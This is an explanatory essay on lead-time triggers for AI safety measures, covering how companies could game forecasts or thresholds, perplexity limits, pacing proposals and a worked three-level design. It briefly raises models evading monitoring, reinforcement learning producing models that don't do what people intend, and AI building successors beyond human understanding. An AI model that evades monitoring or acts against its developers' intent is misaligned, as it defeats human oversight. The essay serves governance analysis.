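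The replacement may have weaknesses too. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) linked the government's warning to recent Anthropic research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though not enough to break them in practice. Anthropic has since said that the research is unrelated to the weaknesses behind the warning, which do not affect the new standards. Security specialists quoted by Otto recommend *crypto-agility*, which means knowing where an organisation uses each encryption method and being able to replace it quickly.

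Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries secret. That makes it harder for attackers to repeat the work, but a bank also cannot use the discoveries to recalculate how long its encryption will last, so it has to rely on the government's word that it should hurry.

The two companies had scheduled a change for several years away but now plan to finish it in about seven months. If they succeed, the original date will have reflected their priorities more than the time the work required. Response time therefore depends partly on how urgent people think the work is, so a company should ask its engineers for two estimates, one for normal working and one for an emergency in which other projects stop. It should plan around the first, because the second assumes that managers will agree there is an emergency as soon as it begins.

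## How could a lead-time trigger be evaded, and what design would make that harder?

Under a lead-time trigger, a company must start paying for a safeguard when the estimated lead time becomes short enough. A longer estimate would save the company money, and the company often knows more than anyone else about how close its models are to the threshold. It could pick forecasters who expect slow progress, or redefine the threshold so that it seems further away. Even an honest company can face a problem, because a safeguard that slows development also lengthens the estimate that triggered it.

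### Who makes the estimate?

The hypothetical company saves $5 million for every month it puts off its safeguard. If its lead-time estimate is too long, nobody can prove it until a model crosses the threshold, and by then the company can call it an honest mistake. The simplest remedy is to have outsiders make the estimate. They need to see unreleased models, or their forecasts will lag behind what the company already knows.

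*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that American law require leading AI companies to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has already begun working with some. The evaluators would mainly check a company's safety practices, but a law could also have them forecast lead time at every review.

Outside evaluation can expose confidential information about a company's progress. When OpenAI published a single measure of its training progress in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Evaluators may also soften their forecasts so that the company keeps working with them. A less demanding but weaker remedy is to separate roles inside the company. *Safety Features for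 a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government AGI project keep the team that estimates risks separate from the team that manages them.

Pooling forecasts makes it harder for any one forecaster to distort the result, but, as with pooled estimates under the EU Code, an average can hide an important early date. Suppose five forecasters give lead times of 12, 20, 24, 30 and 36 months. The average is about 24. If the company replaces the last forecaster with one who says 120, the average rises to 41, and a 30-month trigger is no longer met. The second-earliest estimate is 20 months in both cases, and it would stay at 20 if the earliest forecaster said one month instead of 12. However, a company using the second-earliest estimate will start sooner than most of its forecasters think necessary. This bias toward starting early grows with the size of the pool,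 so the company should fix the number of forecasters in advance.

Companies sometimes also have an incentive to give short lead-time estimates, since investors like to hear that a breakthrough is near. A regulator could use this by requiring a company to give investors and its safety assessors the same forecast. A company that told investors to expect an ability next year would then find it hard to justify a security plan that assumed the ability would arrive in 2030.

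Legal liability would also make evasion harder. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Without that principle, a company could arrange a forecast with a conveniently late date, then argue in its defense that its trigger was never met.

### Moving the threshold

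Some thresholds are so vague that a company could move them without anyone noticing. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared company policies in September 2025, Anthropic had not yet defined the abilities that would require its next level of protection, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would require action. Nobody can forecast when an undefined ability will arrive, so a company should fix the tests, the scores and the supporting software in advance.

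A fixed measure may turn out to be a poor guide to danger. Pachocki has proposed that AI developers agree on *common limits*, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and stay within them until people can better understand and monitor AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Unlike a threshold for a named ability, a limit of this kind could therefore cover dangers that nobody has listed.

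However, Davidmanheim points out that the figures are not comparable between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 900 units. The one that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has an error of 0.9 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,250 has an error of 0.72 and so looks much closer to the limit. Measuring the error per character would remove this difference.

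Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raises a harder problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*: perplexity leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was less capable (137 against 149).

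Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its perplexity look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Kaplan proposes tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, alongside perplexity.

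Using more measures produces more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm at any review, the chance of at least one is 23 percent. That may be acceptable if the first response takes few resources. When a test becomes too easy, the company could run it alongside its replacement for a year and act on whichever gives the earlier date. Otherwise, changing the test could add years to the estimated lead time without anyone noticing.

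### A safeguard that switches itself off

Suppose a company must develop AI at half speed whenever its lead time is under 15 months, and its lead time is now 12 months. Slowing down doubles the lead time to 24 months, so the trigger is no longer met and the company returns to full speed. The lead time then falls back to 12 months, and the company has to slow down again.

To prevent this, forecasters should estimate how long AI would take to cross the threshold *if the company returned to full speed today*. After six months at half speed, the company has made three months' worth of progress, so that estimate is nine months. The real lead time is 18 months if the company continues at half speed, but the trigger stays on. Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecasts already assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

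The disadvantage is that a company gets no credit for slowing down, even if doing so really has delayed the danger. A fair compromise would be to give credit only for a slowdown the company cannot quickly reverse, such as one required by law and checked by auditors.

Some safeguards avoid the problem because they do not slow development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, AI capabilities advance on the same schedule as before. In Gan's simulations, this reduced the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the initial danger was smaller. Taking computing power from capability research as well lowered the probability by at most one more percentage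 point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody has measured.

Random errors can also switch off a safeguard. If the true lead time is 15 months and errors are random, about half the estimates will be above 15. The company could therefore require stronger evidence to relax a safeguard than to start one, such as two consecutive estimates above 21 months. If the true lead time is still 15 months, and errors are independent with a standard deviation of three months, the chance of two such estimates is about 0.05 percent. The real chance is higher, because forecasters who are wrong at one review are often wrong in the same way at the next. If the safeguard is no longer needed, waiting six months for the second estimate costs at least $30 million.

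A missed review should not relax a safeguard. Britain's Ten-Year Rule assumed there would be no major war for ten years, and the ten years restarted every day unless somebody objected. An AI company should instead keep the last estimated arrival date until forecasters replace it, so that lead time keeps falling if nobody holds a review.

### Surprises and false alarms

None of these precautions helps if forecasters fail to anticipate an ability. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical staff report to a project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. The level that requires a report should be well below the level that requires a pause. A company using a lead-time trigger could adopt the same reporting system and add a capability trigger in case its forecasts miss an ability.

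If an unexpected test result sets off the backstop, the safeguard will not be ready and the company will have to halt. At the earlier figure of $300 million a month, a twelve-month halt would cost $3.6 billion, while starting the safeguard a year earlier than the forecast requires would cost $60 million. The earlier start is therefore worth paying for if it has more than about a 1.7 percent chance of avoiding the halt. The company has much less reason to pay for it if the threat to halt is not credible.

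Early starts will often prove unnecessary, and managers who have paid for several may ignore the next alarm. The first steps should therefore be cheap and easy to undo, such as moving staff. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. It could move most of them back within weeks, but could not easily recover the cost of a secure data centre. However, a company may take the cheap first step and never take the next one, so each step needs its own trigger and deadline.

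### Will competitors follow?

A safeguard that slows a company down may simply hand its lead to a rival. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. A lead-time trigger has a similar purpose. But neither Amodei's November proposals nor the main alternatives to them use a forecast as a trigger:

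| Proposal | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | Nobody may use it to improve future models for 60 to 90 days |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A model reaches a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security | A block on its training or deployment |
| OpenAI's common limits | Models reach an agreed limit on perplexity and other measures | Developers go no further until they can monitor AI better |
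| The AI Futures Project's compute cap | A start date, such as January 2027 | Companies may spend only a small share of their computing power on making AI more capable |

Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has also proposed a monthly ceiling on risk, which is a probability trigger.

Amodei wants the waiting period to prevent AI from building its own successors without people understanding what is happening. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Even then, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

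In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if used throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland thinks the trial is also useful as practice. By contrast, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

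These delays are rough estimates because they come from the AI Futures Project's model, which greatly underestimated the acceleration in 2026. But they suggest that a company cannot rely on a waiting period instead of starting early. Two extra months would help little with a safeguard that takes twelve months to build, though an extra year would be enough if the company used it to build the safeguard.

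Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. The two views are compatible because Anthropic's other research continued, so AI progress hardly slowed, but its security staff gained six weeks before they had to protect a new model.

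Whether a company can act alone depends on the safeguard. Better security protects its weights whatever its rivals do, and costs money but sacrifices little of its lead. Restricting research would sacrifice more, so a company might promise to do it only if its rivals did the same. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that this is no easier than acting alone, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were complying, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Irving would rather see a company pause first and resume if nobody follows. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, and move staff to alignment or products instead of dismissing them.

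Better evidence would make conditional promises more credible. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an outside audit. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability work from 64 percent to 19 percent. Auditors would have to settle many borderline cases, since an experiment can improve both safety and capability, and look for computers left out of the log.

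Companies find it hard to agree even when they say they want to. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and stresses how hard it would be to get every leading developer to accept one.

A law would bind all American companies at once. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or release when the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because nobody can yet assess these risks well. Partly for that reason, the AI Futures Project prefers to limit computing power, which auditors can count.

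American law can't restrain China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead, and therefore wants an immediate pause followed by an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A company designing a lead-time trigger can improve its own security without settling this argument, but it needs to know whether its rivals will accept the same limits before it promises to restrict its research for long.

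### A worked design

The design below has three levels, so that a company starts with preparation and restricts its research only when the danger seems close. It uses the Automated Coder as its threshold because that milestone has the most detailed published forecasts. A real rule would need a more measurable threshold, since the definition of an Automated Coder depends on whether a company would rather dismiss its engineers than give up AI, and the company could deny that preference.

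| Level | Trigger | Safeguard | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 10th percentile of lead time falls to 45 months | Prepare the highest level of security, including buildings and hardware | 42 months, including 6 to activate it |
| 2 | The 25th percentile falls to 15 months | Protect model weights against theft by determined groups | 12 months |
| 3 | The median falls to 9 months | Activate the highest security, and limit the use of new models in AI research | 6 months |

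The response times are illustrative, and each trigger adds a three-month margin. Level 1 begins with designs, recruitment and options on suitable sites, and the company signs the large contracts only if the next review confirms the forecast.

The right percentile rises with the cost of the restrictions. Suppose the Level 3 restrictions cost $300 million a month and prevent half of an average monthly loss of $1.25 billion, or $625 million. By the cost-loss rule, the right percentile is 300 divided by 625, or the 48th, close to the median.

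Outside forecasters with access to unreleased models review the estimates every three months, assuming that development continues at full speed, and the company acts on the second-earliest estimate. It relaxes a safeguard level only after two consecutive estimates are at least six months longer than the trigger. If tests show that a model has crossed the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops developing more capable models until the safeguards are in place.

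### When would each level have fired in 2026?

Only the August forecasts include 10th percentiles. Drawing a straight line between the 10th percentile and the median gives a rough 25th percentile. These are the lead times in months, counted from August 2026:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile (Level 1 fires at 45) | 25th percentile (Level 2 fires at 15) | Median (Level 3 fires at 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
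| Kokotajlo | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Halstead | 5 | 14 | 29 |
| Lifland | 10 | 22 | 41 |

Level 1 had been triggered for all three by August, and almost certainly before the year began. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. If the ratio of 10th percentile to median lead time was the same as in August, their 10th percentiles were about 15 and 18 months away, far below 45 months. To have the highest level of security working by the end of 2027, a company would have had to start in mid-2024.

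Level 2 fired for Kokotajlo and Halstead by August. In April, when Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier, Kokotajlo's 25th percentile was probably about 16 months away, so a company that checked monthly might have started in May. Level 2 fired for Lifland in November, and by then all three forecasters thought even a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027. An Automated Coder comes no later than that, so their medians for it were at most 14 months away.

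It is uncertain whether Level 3 fired in November, because the forecasters published dates only for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes after the Automated Coder. Level 3 required a median of August 2027 or earlier for the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Model, adjusted to match METR's findings, gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would have triggered Level 3 easily. Extending the trend in how much research Anthropic had automated put the Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027, so Level 3 would have fired only if the Automated Coder came several months earlier. A gap that long is plausible, since Kokotajlo's August medians for the two milestones were about 13 months apart, but faster progress would shorten it.

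A company that started Level 2 in August 2026 would finish in August 2027, which is too late if the February date is right but possibly in time if the later one is. Only part of Level 3 would be available. A company that began Level 1 at the start of 2026 could restrict how its researchers used new models, but it would not have the buildings and hardware ready until 2029. If a model crossed the threshold in 2027, the company would have to halt, perhaps for two years, or break its own rule.

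The choice of percentile changes the start of Level 2 by several months. This table shows which 2026 forecast would first have met its 15-month trigger, using the August proportions to estimate the missing percentiles:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January or April | August | August |
| Halstead | August or earlier | August or earlier | November |
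| Lifland | April | November | November |

Correcting for past errors matters about as much. If the company had halved the August lead times, as the size of recent revisions suggests it should have, Level 2 would have fired in August for all three forecasters, and Level 3 for Kokotajlo.

The choice between specialists and a broad panel matters far more. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AGI in 2050, 24 years away. AGI as the panel defines it is more demanding than an Automated Coder, so the dates are not strictly comparable. But even dividing the 24 years by four to allow for past errors would leave a median lead time of six years, far too long to set off Level 3. The panel might still have set off Level 1, which depends on the 10th percentile. Lifland's median was also about six years away at the start of 2026, and his 10th percentile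 was probably about 18 months away.

Using the second-earliest estimate guards against this only if the pool includes at least two forecasters who follow the latest evidence closely. Level 2 would have fired by August with Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland in the pool, no matter how many members of the panel joined them, but it might not have fired at all with only one of the three. Someone other than the company should therefore choose the forecasters.
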